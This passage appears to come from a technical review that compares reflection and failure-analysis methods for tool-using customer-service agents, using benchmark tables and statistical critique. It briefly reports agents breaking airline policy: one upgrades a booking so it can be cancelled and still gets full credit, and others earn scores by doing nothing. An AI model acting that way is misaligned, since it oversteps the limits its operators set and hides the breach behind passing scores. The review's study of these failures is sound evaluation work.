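| Airline, 14B | 18.4 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Airline, 32B | 30.4 | 17.6 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Airline, 72B | 24.4 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Retail, 4B | 17.2 | 24.9 | 31.3 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Retail, 14B | 25.2 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 37.9 |
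| Retail, 32B | 38.0 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Retail, 72B | 43.5 | 19.7 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

And these are the pass^5 scores:

| Domain and model | ReAct | Function calling | Self-reflection | IRMA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 4B | 26.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Airline, 14B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Airline, 32B | 14.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Airline, 72B | 10.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
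| Retail, 4B | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Retail, 14B | 12.1 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| Retail, 32B | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Retail, 72B | 20.9 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 27.0 |

Reflection beat ReAct in five of the eight cases at pass^1 but only three at pass^5. Reflection could raise an agent's average success rate without making it much more dependable, as it did for GPT-4o on airline tasks.

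The effect of reflection did not grow with model size. On retail tasks, reflection changed pass^1 by +14.1 points for the 4B model, +6.9 for the 14B, −11.3 for the 32B and −0.6 for the 72B. On airline tasks, the changes were +1.2, +2.8, −5.2 and +3.6, in the same order. The smallest model had the largest gain, on retail tasks, and the 32B model got worse in both domains, although Shinn and colleagues expected reflection to become more useful as models improved. The 72B model belongs to an older generation, so size is an imperfect guide to quality in this group.

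FAMA beat reflection on both measures in all eight cases. It also had the highest pass^1 of any method in seven of the eight. The exception was the 32B model on airline tasks, where ReAct scored 30.4% and FAMA 26.8%, although FAMA solved nine of those tasks in all five runs, compared with seven for ReAct.

IRMA did much worse here than with GPT-4o. Reflection beat it in six of the eight cases at pass^1 and in five at pass^5, with one tie. A method based on failure analysis can therefore lose to general reflection when the failures it analyzed came from another model. This supports Saeidi and colleagues' argument that developers should diagnose the model they plan to use. FAMA's remedy was simple, since its helpers were mostly IRMA's without the tool suggestions. Extra information that GPT-4o could use may have distracted the Qwen models.

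### How much of FAMA's lead could be chance?

On pass^5, FAMA leads reflection by six, two, five and two tasks in the airline domain, from the smallest model to the largest. In retail, it leads by four, four, five and ten tasks, in the same order. Each airline task is worth two points, and each retail task is worth 0.9.

The pass^1 scores use every run and are less noisy. At a success rate of about 30%, the average of 250 airline runs has a standard error of up to 3 points, and the gap between two methods has a standard error of up to 4. For the 575 retail runs, the standard error of the gap is a little under 3. By this rough measure, FAMA is clearly ahead of reflection with the 14B model on airline tasks (15.6 points) and the 32B model on retail tasks (13.8), and probably ahead with the 14B model on retail tasks (5.8). The other five leads range from 1.2 to 4.4 points, and each could be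 due to chance.

It is unlikely that all eight of FAMA's leads are due to chance. If the methods were equally good and each case were a coin toss, FAMA would win all eight about once in 256 tries. But a built-in advantage for FAMA might explain the leads.

One of the wins over ReAct is also doubtful. For the 32B model on retail tasks, ReAct's listed pass^5 is 10.0%, which would be 11.5 of the 115 tasks, not a whole number. It also conflicts with the other listed scores. Combined with the pass^4 of 15.3%, it would mean that ReAct solved 26.5% of tasks in exactly four of five trials. Pass^3 would then be at least 20.6%, but the listed figure is 18.8%. The scores for k = 2, 3 and 4 fit only a pass^5 between 12.2% and 13.9%, so FAMA's 12.2% would at best tie ReAct.

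The airline results also call for caution because all the Qwen agents scored below the 38% that an agent can get on the original airline tasks by doing nothing. The 4B model's ReAct score drops only slightly, from 32% at pass^1 to 26% at pass^5, as one would expect if the agent earned much of its credit by doing little. Reflection may have encouraged it to attempt more changes, which would explain how its pass^1 could rise slightly while its pass^5 fell to 14%, but confirming this would require checking the trajectories.

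### What the FAMA comparison leaves uncontrolled

Saeidi and colleagues describe their reflection baseline in two sentences. They do not specify the prompt, the number of rounds, or whether the agent revises a tool call before or after it takes effect. The last omission matters most, because a critique is of little use once a refund has gone through. They name Self-RAG as an inspiration and cite Self-Refine and Reflexion, but these three methods work quite differently. FAMA therefore beat one form of reflection, which a developer could not rebuild from the description.

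It is also a different system from the policy-checking baseline in the IRMA experiments. Saeidi and colleagues left that baseline out of their main comparison, so FAMA has not been compared with this stronger, policy-aware kind of reflection. They describe the baseline as an enhanced version of IRMA that had done better than the standard one, and leave combining it with FAMA for later. But in Mishra and colleagues' paper, self-reflection was a competing method, and IRMA outperformed it.

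FAMA also had 72B helpers for every agent, while Saeidi and colleagues do not mention a larger model helping the reflecting agent. This problem largely disappears for the 72B agent, which is the same model as its helpers. For that agent, FAMA's lead over reflection at pass^1 is only 1.3 points on retail tasks and 1.2 on airline tasks, compared with an average of 7.4 points for the three smaller models. The smaller lead is consistent with the large helpers accounting for part of the gain. They cannot account for all of it, since IRMA used the same 72B helpers and usually scored lower than reflection.

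With the 72B agent, FAMA's remaining advantage is consistency. It solved 31 retail tasks in all five runs, compared with 21 for reflection, but both methods solved 38 in at least four runs. GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern with IRMA, which makes this finding more credible than any single score.

Saeidi and colleagues also chose FAMA's helpers on the same tasks that produced its final scores, and describe no separate set of tasks for the final evaluation. They tried different memory lengths on these tasks too, and call the resulting setups the "best" configurations. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate a method's performance. They report no similar search over versions of the reflection prompt.

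IRMA has a milder form of this problem. Mishra and colleagues designed it after reading GPT-4o's failures on all the τ-bench tasks, but they used the same design throughout.

The same group built both the methods and the reflection baselines, so it also had more reason to improve the methods than the baselines. This is normal in such research and does not imply bad faith, but it makes an outside test valuable, especially one in which people who favour reflection design the reflecting agent.

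Saeidi and colleagues answer some of these concerns. A second judge model recommended the same helpers, and other sets of helpers did worse. They also tested FAMA on two other benchmarks, though they repeated the diagnosis of each model's failures on those benchmarks. In their limitations section, they discuss the fixed pool of helpers and the narrow range of settings, but not the lack of held-out tasks or the size of the helpers.

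FAMA's headline gain of up to 25% on τ-bench "over baselines" depends on which baseline is used. The only gap of about that size at pass^1 is with the 72B model on retail tasks, where FAMA scored 44.2% and function calling scored 19.7%. Function calling did unusually badly with that model, scoring lower than it did with the 4B model in both domains. FAMA led ReAct by 0.7 points on the same tasks with the same model.

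### Critics from other models

Another experiment helps explain the 32B model's poor result. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared critics trained to judge an agent's actions with larger models that were only prompted to do so. The critic reviewed each action by the agent, Qwen3-32B, before it took effect. If the critic objected, the agent received its reasons and could revise the action.

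| Critic | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 33.0% | 8.2% | 29.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 17.0% | 2.6% | 29.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 20.9% | 1.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 19.1% | 6.1% | 29.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 35.0% | 10.0% | 26.5% | 12.0% |

All three prompted critics cut the retail success rate by at least 12 points and left the airline rate about the same. The 11.3-point drop in the FAMA experiments was therefore probably not due only to one badly written prompt. A weak critic does not explain it either, since GPT-4.1 lowered success the most on average. The critics flagged many correct actions as wrong, which led to needless revisions. The trained critic avoided the drop on retail tasks, the kind it was trained on, but did not help on airline tasks.

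Baseline scores also vary between papers, even with the same model. ReAct with Qwen3-32B scored 38.0% on retail tasks in the FAMA paper and 33.0% in *CAST*. With Qwen3-4B, the basic agent scored 17.2% in the FAMA paper and 7.2% in *CAST*, barely above the 6% for doing nothing. GPT-4o with function calling scored 35.2% on airline tasks in the original τ-bench paper and 42.4% in Mishra and colleagues' tests. These differences of five to ten points are as large as many of the gains reported for the methods, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

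Letting a model think for longer may matter more than either approach on some tasks. In *CAST*, Qwen3-32B scored 43.0% on airline tasks with its reasoning mode on and 29.6% with it off. On retail tasks, the score changed only from 33.0% to 34.1%, and consistency hardly changed in either domain. Saeidi and colleagues left reasoning modes out of their main FAMA comparison because the extra text can fill the model's context in long conversations.

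### An outside test of reflection

Ge and colleagues at Amazon Web Services provide the main comparison from outside this group. In their tests, reflection within a run raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate over ReAct by 4.9 points on retail tasks and 2.1 points on airline tasks. Overall, reflection on retail tasks helped Claude, made no difference on average for GPT-4o and hurt Qwen3-32B.

The studies used different models, and reflection also occurred at different times. Ge and colleagues' agent reflects only after an unexpected reply from the customer, so it doesn't reflect during routine conversations. A critic that reviews every action has dozens of chances to flag a correct one as wrong. Developers who want to try reflection in customer service might do well to start with a trigger like Ge and colleagues'.

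SaMuLe, the critic that Ge and colleagues trained, did better still. This independent group also found that using knowledge of earlier failures works better than reflecting without it, though the group trained a model instead of adding helpers. Unfortunately, they report only average success rates for τ-bench, not consistency, where IRMA and FAMA had their clearest advantage.

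## Whether an agent can find its own mistakes

Reflection may have added so little on τ-bench because the agents misjudged their own work. Both approaches need a correct diagnosis. In general self-reflection, the agent must diagnose its own mistakes, often partway through a conversation and without knowing whether anything has gone wrong. In structured failure analysis, a separate analyst examines a complete run that it knows has failed, using a list of possible causes. The analyst's task is easier, but its diagnosis is often wrong too.

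### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) begin by asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no new information. In a comparison version, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched.

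| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When an answer key limits review to wrong answers, no correct answer can be changed, so the score cannot fall. Without the key, the models changed some correct answers to wrong ones, and in maths GPT-3.5 did this more often than it corrected wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved on the accuracy of the first answers.

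Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a share p of first answers is correct, and a review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the correct ones. Then:

change in accuracy = f × (1 − p) − b × p

GPT-4 got 191 of its 200 maths questions right at first, so a perfect review could correct only nine answers. A review that changed one in twenty of the correct answers to wrong ones would lose about ten. A customer-service agent fails more often, so a review has more to gain. Even so, the prompted critics in *CAST* must have made Qwen3-32B fail more than a third of the retail runs it would otherwise have completed, and a larger share if they also rescued some runs.

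Huang and colleagues also repeated the Self-Refine task of writing with a list of required words. In the original experiment, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its own and 75.1% with Self-Refine's review added. IRMA is based on the same reasoning.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and found no study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, when developers had trained it on a lot of correction data, or when the task made checking unusually easy, for example because the answer could be split into parts. Models had more trouble producing good feedback than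 acting on it. Reflexion's results fit this account, because its programming agent did worse than plain GPT-4 when it reflected without running tests.

### Does the model miss the error, or not look for it?

These results come from models that are now old, and they leave the cause open. A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because it does not question its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error in different parts of a conversation. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the program inserts this into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The measure is:

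blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of users' errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

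This is encouraging for reflection, since a one-word prompt takes almost no effort to add. It is also a reason to have a separate helper read the agent's plan as someone else's work. But Tsui planted these errors, and many were trivial. When he attributed to the user real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

The tests used maths, logic and factual questions. *ToolCritic* (2025) reports that models also had trouble identifying their own mistakes in conversations where they used tools, and needed outside feedback.

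### Errors with and without a signal

A tool-using agent does get some outside feedback, because tools reject certain calls. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of tool-call error: wrong tools, invented tools, wrong parameter names, wrong values, and environment errors. An invented tool or a wrong parameter name will normally produce an error message. A wrong tool or a wrong value may not, because the call can still be valid. For example, an agent that enters the wrong value may exchange the wrong chair and be told that the exchange succeeded.

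On τ-bench, most of the mistakes that cause a run to fail do not trigger an explicit error or refusal. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on the 115 retail tasks and labelled the 39 failures by hand. For each failed run, they identified the critical failure, the first one from which the agent did not recover, and assigned it to one of nine categories. Three of these categories require an explicit error or refusal: a malformed call, a block by a safety or access rule, and a system failure. Only one of the 39 critical failures fell into these three categories, compared with ten of 44 in Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and reads files.

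The airline tasks of τ²-bench have the same problem. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy document warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. In 54 of 100 runs, Qwen3-235B made at least one database change that was not in the answer key. In 35 of those runs it only made extra changes, in nine it used the right tools with wrong details, and in ten it did both.

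Even the final score can miss an error, as Yao and colleagues noted of τ-bench. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, cancelled both without checking whether any flights had been flown, and received full credit. *Soteria* counts 29 violations by this agent across 50 airline tasks. The upgrade is a debatable example because the final database matched the answer key, and whoever wrote the key presumably thought the policy allowed it.

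A developer can make some silent errors visible to the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a program that checks each call against the policy and denies those that break it. The program denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs and 131 of 1,368 retail runs. The agent usually recovered, succeeding in 52 of those airline runs and 108 of those retail runs. However, some of these runs might have succeeded without the check, and many denials had a simple remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm.

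Such a program would not have helped Mei Davis, because her return broke no rule when the agent filed it.

### Detecting, locating and diagnosing a failure

To reflect accurately on a failed run, a model must notice that the run went wrong, find the steps where it happened and identify the cause. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately on 1,821 stored runs from text games, household and science simulations, grid navigation, shopping and travel planning. The questions about the cause specified which steps to look at, so that a mistake in finding those steps could not affect the model's answer.

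| Test | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting room for improvement | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Locating the failure, average overlap | 57% | 46% |
| Choosing the right kind of failure | 55.8% | 45.1% |
| Explaining the cause, score from a judge model | 75.4 | 59.7 |

Overlap is the number of steps in both the model's range and the correct range, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the failure covers steps 12 to 16 and the model's range is steps 10 to 14, the overlap is 3 out of 7, or 43%.

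The high detection scores do not mean much, because the researchers selected runs that contained failures. A model that always answered "yes" would also have scored very well. On travel planning, where the errors were subtler, GPT-4.1 scored 66% and Qwen3-32B 60%.

Both models got all three answers right for less than 30% of runs. A location counted as right if the overlap was at least 60%. Wrong diagnoses caused more of the failures than wrong locations did.

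*BenchTrace* also tests whether an agent that has seen a failure avoids a similar one later. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed the first failure, and in 37.3% of the other cases. However, agents whose model had located the failure correctly avoided the repeat less often (34.6%) than the rest (39.6%).

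In the published numbers, 363 of the 745 cases with a correct location also had a correct diagnosis. In the other 382, the model found the right steps but gave the wrong cause, and the agent avoided repeating the mistake only about 21% of the time. A wrong explanation of the right step may lead an agent to change something that was not broken. The mix of tasks could also explain some of this low rate, because household failures were easier than average to locate and agents repeated them most often.

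### How much a correct diagnosis is worth

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues took the opposite approach and told agents what was wrong. In June 2026 they released ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. The tools may have outdated documentation, garble the agent's request, crash, return oddly formatted results or contradict one another, but every task can still be solved. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%.

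After the first failed tool response, the agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. This suggests that they often did not work out what had failed, though the prompt also instructed them to retry a failed tool or use another. Whether they retried or switched tools mattered little. Both strong and weak models retried often, and the models that often switched were only average.

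The models also often failed when they received an error message. On average, they solved 58% of tasks with oddly formatted results but only about 33% of those in which a tool crashed or timed out, even though a crash is much easier to notice. An agent that knows a call has failed still has to decide whether to wait, change the request or look elsewhere.

The researchers then tested five models on 200 tasks. They gave agents that failed either a short hint about the problem with the tools or ten more rounds without a hint. The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, and the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. Hints recovered 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost because of the faulty tools.

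The agents could therefore carry out many repairs that they could not work out for themselves, much as GPT-3.5 improved in the Self-Refine experiments once it was told which maths answers were wrong. But these were ideal hints, because a model wrote them while planting the faults, and the agent got one only after it had failed the task. Some hints also seem to have included part of the fix, since the agents' instructions mention hints that require them to convert a value to another format. The experiment measures how much an almost perfect diagnosis helps, but a real analyst would have to work out that diagnosis from the trajectory.

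### How often separate analysts are right

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models can do this for teams of agents. They define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a run τ, an error by agent i at step t is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with that step corrected) = 0

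If there are several such errors, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels, so the task is hard for people too.

GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the mistaken step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason at length, were not consistently better. Accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero in the longest logs.

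Newer models have helped only in some cases. In Bi, Gao and colleagues' *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 found the step in 34% of the shorter logs from this collection, compared with 15% for GPT-4o using the same step-by-step method. In the longer logs, DeepSeek-V3.2 found it in 16% and GPT-4o in 17%.

The AgentRx results are more relevant here because they include τ-bench. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 each failed run and the definitions of the categories, and asked for the critical step and its category. They then added evidence from automatic checks, which a model writes from the tool descriptions, the company policy and the run so far. In one run, the agent told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options. A check counted the options in the tool's response and found the number was wrong. GPT-5 gets a list of the failed checks with the evidence for each, but may decide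 that a violation did not matter.

| Judge and information, 39 τ-bench runs | Right step | Right category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, run and definitions | 29.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5, with failed checks | 42.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with failed checks and questions for each category | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| o3, run and definitions | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| o3, with failed checks and questions for each category | 34.2% | 41.0% |

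The checks clearly helped GPT-5, though its 13-point increase amounts to only five of the 39 runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained less, with its accuracy on the category rising from 21.4% to 28.2%. Even the best analyst was wrong more often than right, even though all of them knew that the run had failed. An agent that reviews its own work during a conversation doesn't know this and can't see what happens next.

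The plain GPT-5 judge scored 30.8%, below the 33.3% it would have scored by labeling every run "under-specified user intent". That label applied to a third of the runs and covers cases where the agent lacked a piece of information and went ahead without it or failed to ask.

Bi and colleagues found a similar benefit from structured checks. They took successful runs, planted one of ten kinds of failure in each, and kept 303 that then failed. When asked to diagnose these runs directly, GPT-5.1 identified the right kind of failure in 18% to 19% of cases and the right step in 2% to 4%. Their system, AgentScope, first divides the run into labelled steps and then checks for each kind of failure separately, much like FAMA's four analysts. With the same model, it identified the right kind of failure in about 45% of cases and the right step in about 30%. The 45% figure is generous because an answer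 counts as correct if any one of the kinds of failure it lists is right. GPT-4o did almost as well as GPT-5.1, so the procedure mattered more than the choice between these two models.

### Can the category help if the step is wrong?

How accurate a diagnosis must be depends on how the developer uses it. Reflection changes what an agent does next in a single case, and the *BenchTrace* results suggest that a partly correct diagnosis is of little use for this. AgentDebug's feedback on single runs also depends on finding the root error. FAMA draws its recommendations from many failed runs, so it needs only the most common causes of failure, not the exact step where each run went wrong.

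Zhang and colleagues totaled the diagnoses across runs for only one system. There, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, although the methods were often wrong about individual runs. The researchers conclude that totals are a better basis for improving a system than single diagnoses.

An analyst that often mislabels failures can rank the types of failure correctly only if its mistakes are spread across them. Suppose 100 failed runs include 50 broken rules, 30 misunderstandings and 20 early endings. An analyst that is right 40% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two types would report, on average, 35, 33 and 32. The order is still correct, but the differences are so small that chance could easily change it, so the developer would need many more runs to be confident. An analyst that always mistakes broken rules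 for misunderstandings would give the wrong order however many runs it read.

AgentRx has this second problem on τ-bench. Given the failed checks and the category questions, GPT-5 recognised every case in which the agent had misread a tool's output, and about two-thirds of those in which it had ignored its instructions. It recognised no cases of under-specified intent, the largest category. A developer who relied on these totals would work on how the agent reads tool results and not learn that it should ask more questions. The people who read failed conversations for Mishra and colleagues did spot this problem, which led to IRMA's FACT prompt.

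FAMA could have a similar gap. Its two judge models agreed on the leading categories, but two models can miss the same mistakes, and Saeidi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 20 minutes on each τ-bench run. At that rate, one person could label all 39 failures for such a comparison in 13 hours.

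## Whether the gain comes from the diagnosis or from another attempt

An agent that fails a task may succeed on its next attempt even if it has learned nothing from the failure. If its chance of success is 20% each time, at least one of three attempts will succeed in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of cases. A method that adds a critique between attempts can therefore look effective even when most of the gain comes from the extra attempts. Similarly, helper agents add model calls, and a developer might gain as much by using the same computation for longer reasoning or several drafts.

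Supporters of reflection and of failure analysis both need to show that the feedback itself helps. A fair test compares an agent that gets feedback with one that gets the same number of attempts, or the same amount of computation, but no feedback.

### Replaying 536 failed runs

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems (AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI). The tasks include looking up orders in an online shop and finding facts on public websites. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and the researchers tried to repair each failed run in several ways.

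Three of the methods start the whole task again, up to three times. In a plain rerun, the agents learn only that an earlier attempt failed or was uncertain. In self-reflection, they also see the failed answer and are asked why it may be wrong. The critic method gives them the failed answer with fixed advice to check their assumptions and evidence.

The other methods change a single step and keep everything before it the same. A program called SymTrace records every model response and tool result in the failed run. To replay the run, it restarts the system, checks that each request matches the original, and answers with the recorded response. At the chosen step, it adds an instruction to the prompt and lets the models and tools respond live from then on. If the run now succeeds, the reason cannot be a lucky change in an earlier step.

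The program uses fixed rules to choose the step to revise, checking for four symptoms: breaking a requirement of the task, repeating actions without progress, carrying on despite an unresolved error, and taking an action that does not fit the plan or the evidence. For example, one agent had to find a route from Stephen King's home town to the nearest national park, but it went back to the same Wikipedia page about him instead of looking for the park. A judge model confirms or rejects each symptom without seeing the correct answer. The program then gives the agent the confirmed symptoms and the evidence, and tells it to revise that step.

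| Method | Attempts | Runs repaired, of 536 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with critic's advice | Up to 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Change at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |
| Change at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Change at a flagged step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than simply rerunning the task. Plain reruns repaired 29 runs that reflection did not, and reflection repaired 15 that plain reruns did not. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The differences were not statistically significant within any of the three systems. Reflection may have done slight harm, but it is safer to conclude that it added nothing.

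Changing a flagged step repaired nearly three times as many runs as plain reruns did, even though it was allowed one attempt and the reruns were allowed three. The replay alone does not explain this, because changing a random step used the same replay and repaired only 20 runs. The result is consistent with the ToolBench-X experiment, in which a hint about the fault helped agents far more than ten extra rounds did.

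A successful run can also fail by chance when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed rerun. A single success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they retrieved did not contain the data. With reflection or the critic's advice, the agents reported that they could not determine the answer. In a plain rerun, they guessed 30% from general weather patterns and said so, and the rerun was counted as a repair.

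### What the replay experiment leaves open

This experiment tested a weak form of reflection, in which the agents saw only the final answer of the failed run, and saw that same answer before every new attempt. In Reflexion, the model reads the whole trajectory and keeps its earlier critiques. An agent that knows only that its answer was "58.99" is unlikely to work out which step went wrong. The experiment therefore supports giving agents detailed evidence over vaguely asking them to reconsider, but a reflecting agent with the same evidence might have done much better.

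The flagged-step method also combines a well-chosen step with specific advice, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two separately. Giving the generic instruction at the flagged step would have shown how much the choice of step mattered on its own.

All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all the tasks involved the web. The setup may also have been faulty. In two of the four failures the paper prints in detail, the shop's address was an unfilled placeholder, so the agent could not have opened the site. If many runs had this problem, that would help explain why every method failed so often, and it would be worth checking how the repaired runs got their answers.

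The log also contains only 1,021 calls for plain reruns, although the 499 runs that stayed unrepaired after three attempts account for at least 1,497 attempts. Either some calls were not logged or many attempts ended before making a call. In the second case, plain reruns had fewer chances to repair a run than the comparison suggests.

Finally, the researchers intervened only in runs that had failed. A company would have to use the symptom rules in every conversation, so some flags would interrupt an agent that was doing well. The prompted critics in *CAST* caused this kind of harm on retail tasks.

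### Reflection against plain retries

*VRL-Bench* (2026) found that an agent can solve questions it missed at first by retrying without stored reflections. This never happened in the original HotPotQA results for Reflexion, which seemed to rule out luck. Over five attempts at 100 HotPotQA questions in *VRL-Bench*, the agent without stored reflections went from 36% to 50%, a gain of 14 questions. When the agent saw its reflections on every later attempt, it led by one or two questions on the second, third and fourth attempts but finished at 49%.

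Reflections were more useful in ALFWorld, where a note about an object's location stays true on the next attempt. Showing the agent its reflections only some of the time raised the average success rate across attempts by 7.1 points over plain retries (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3).

Seeing a failed attempt can also hinder a model's next one. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models that saw their own failed program often wrote almost the same one again. A written reflection cut these near-copies by about a third, but starting afresh worked at least as well and used fewer tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection scored 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts and used 5.5 times as many output tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were about equal, but reflection still used 2.5 times as many tokens.

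*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gave each method the same number of generated tokens, again with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method did significantly better than drawing more samples, and six did significantly worse. All six ask the model to judge or rewrite its own output.

Repeated sampling helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. A model with a 1% chance of success would need 69 samples to have an even chance of producing a correct answer, and the system would still have to identify it. Reflection can sometimes raise the model's chance of success. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) prompted a model to reconsider its answers to reasoning problems, and on some problems its success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds. On others it stayed the same or fell. The prompt also let the model reason more, so the gains may not come from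 criticism itself.

### Accuracy and tokens for ReAct agents

Simhadri (2026) measured the cost of several additions to ReAct in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout. HotPotQA and FEVER, where the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, require repeated searches. GSM8K's school maths problems need only a calculator.

The additions work as follows:

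- **Majority vote** runs the agent three times and takes the most common answer.
- **Synthesis** also runs it three times, then has the model write a final answer from all three runs.
- **Revision** has the model check one finished run and correct the answer without using any more tools.
- **Reflexion** allows up to seven attempts, with a critique after each failure.

| Method | HotPotQA accuracy | Tokens | FEVER accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
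|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3% | 9,162 | 62.2% | 3,508 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| Revision | 39.2% | 12,399 | 63.7% | 5,996 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Majority vote | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63.3% | 10,752 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Synthesis | 42.8% | 35,398 | 66.7% | 15,037 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
| Reflexion | 46.0% | 46,567 | 78.4% | 18,715 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

Reflexion has the highest accuracy on both search tasks, but the program checked its answers against the answer key and stopped retrying once one was correct, so it never risked replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Simhadri warns that both the accuracy and the token counts are therefore too favourable. FEVER has only three possible answers, so an agent with up to seven attempts could find the right one largely by elimination. On HotPotQA, a majority vote that didn't use the answer key came within two points of Reflexion's accuracy with about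 60% as many tokens. The results lack a needed comparison with plain ReAct given seven attempts and the same stopping rule.

Revision is the closest of these methods to reflection within a run. It added ten points in maths while using 28% more tokens, but only one or two points on the search tasks. A model can redo a calculation from the text in front of it, but an agent that never found the right article can't get the missing fact by rereading the run.

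Simhadri also compares the methods at equal token budgets, but without stopping any agent when it reached a limit. The calculation orders the finished questions from fewest tokens used to most and counts how many fit within a budget. By this measure, plain ReAct is best on a small budget, while Reflexion leads on the search tasks once the budget is about five times what ReAct uses. A real system cannot know in advance which questions will use few tokens. The questions on which Reflexion used the most tokens were nearly always ones it got wrong seven times. Even so, Reflexion solved 40 FEVER claims and 11 HotPotQA questions that no other method solved.

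### Reflection with a fixed number of retries

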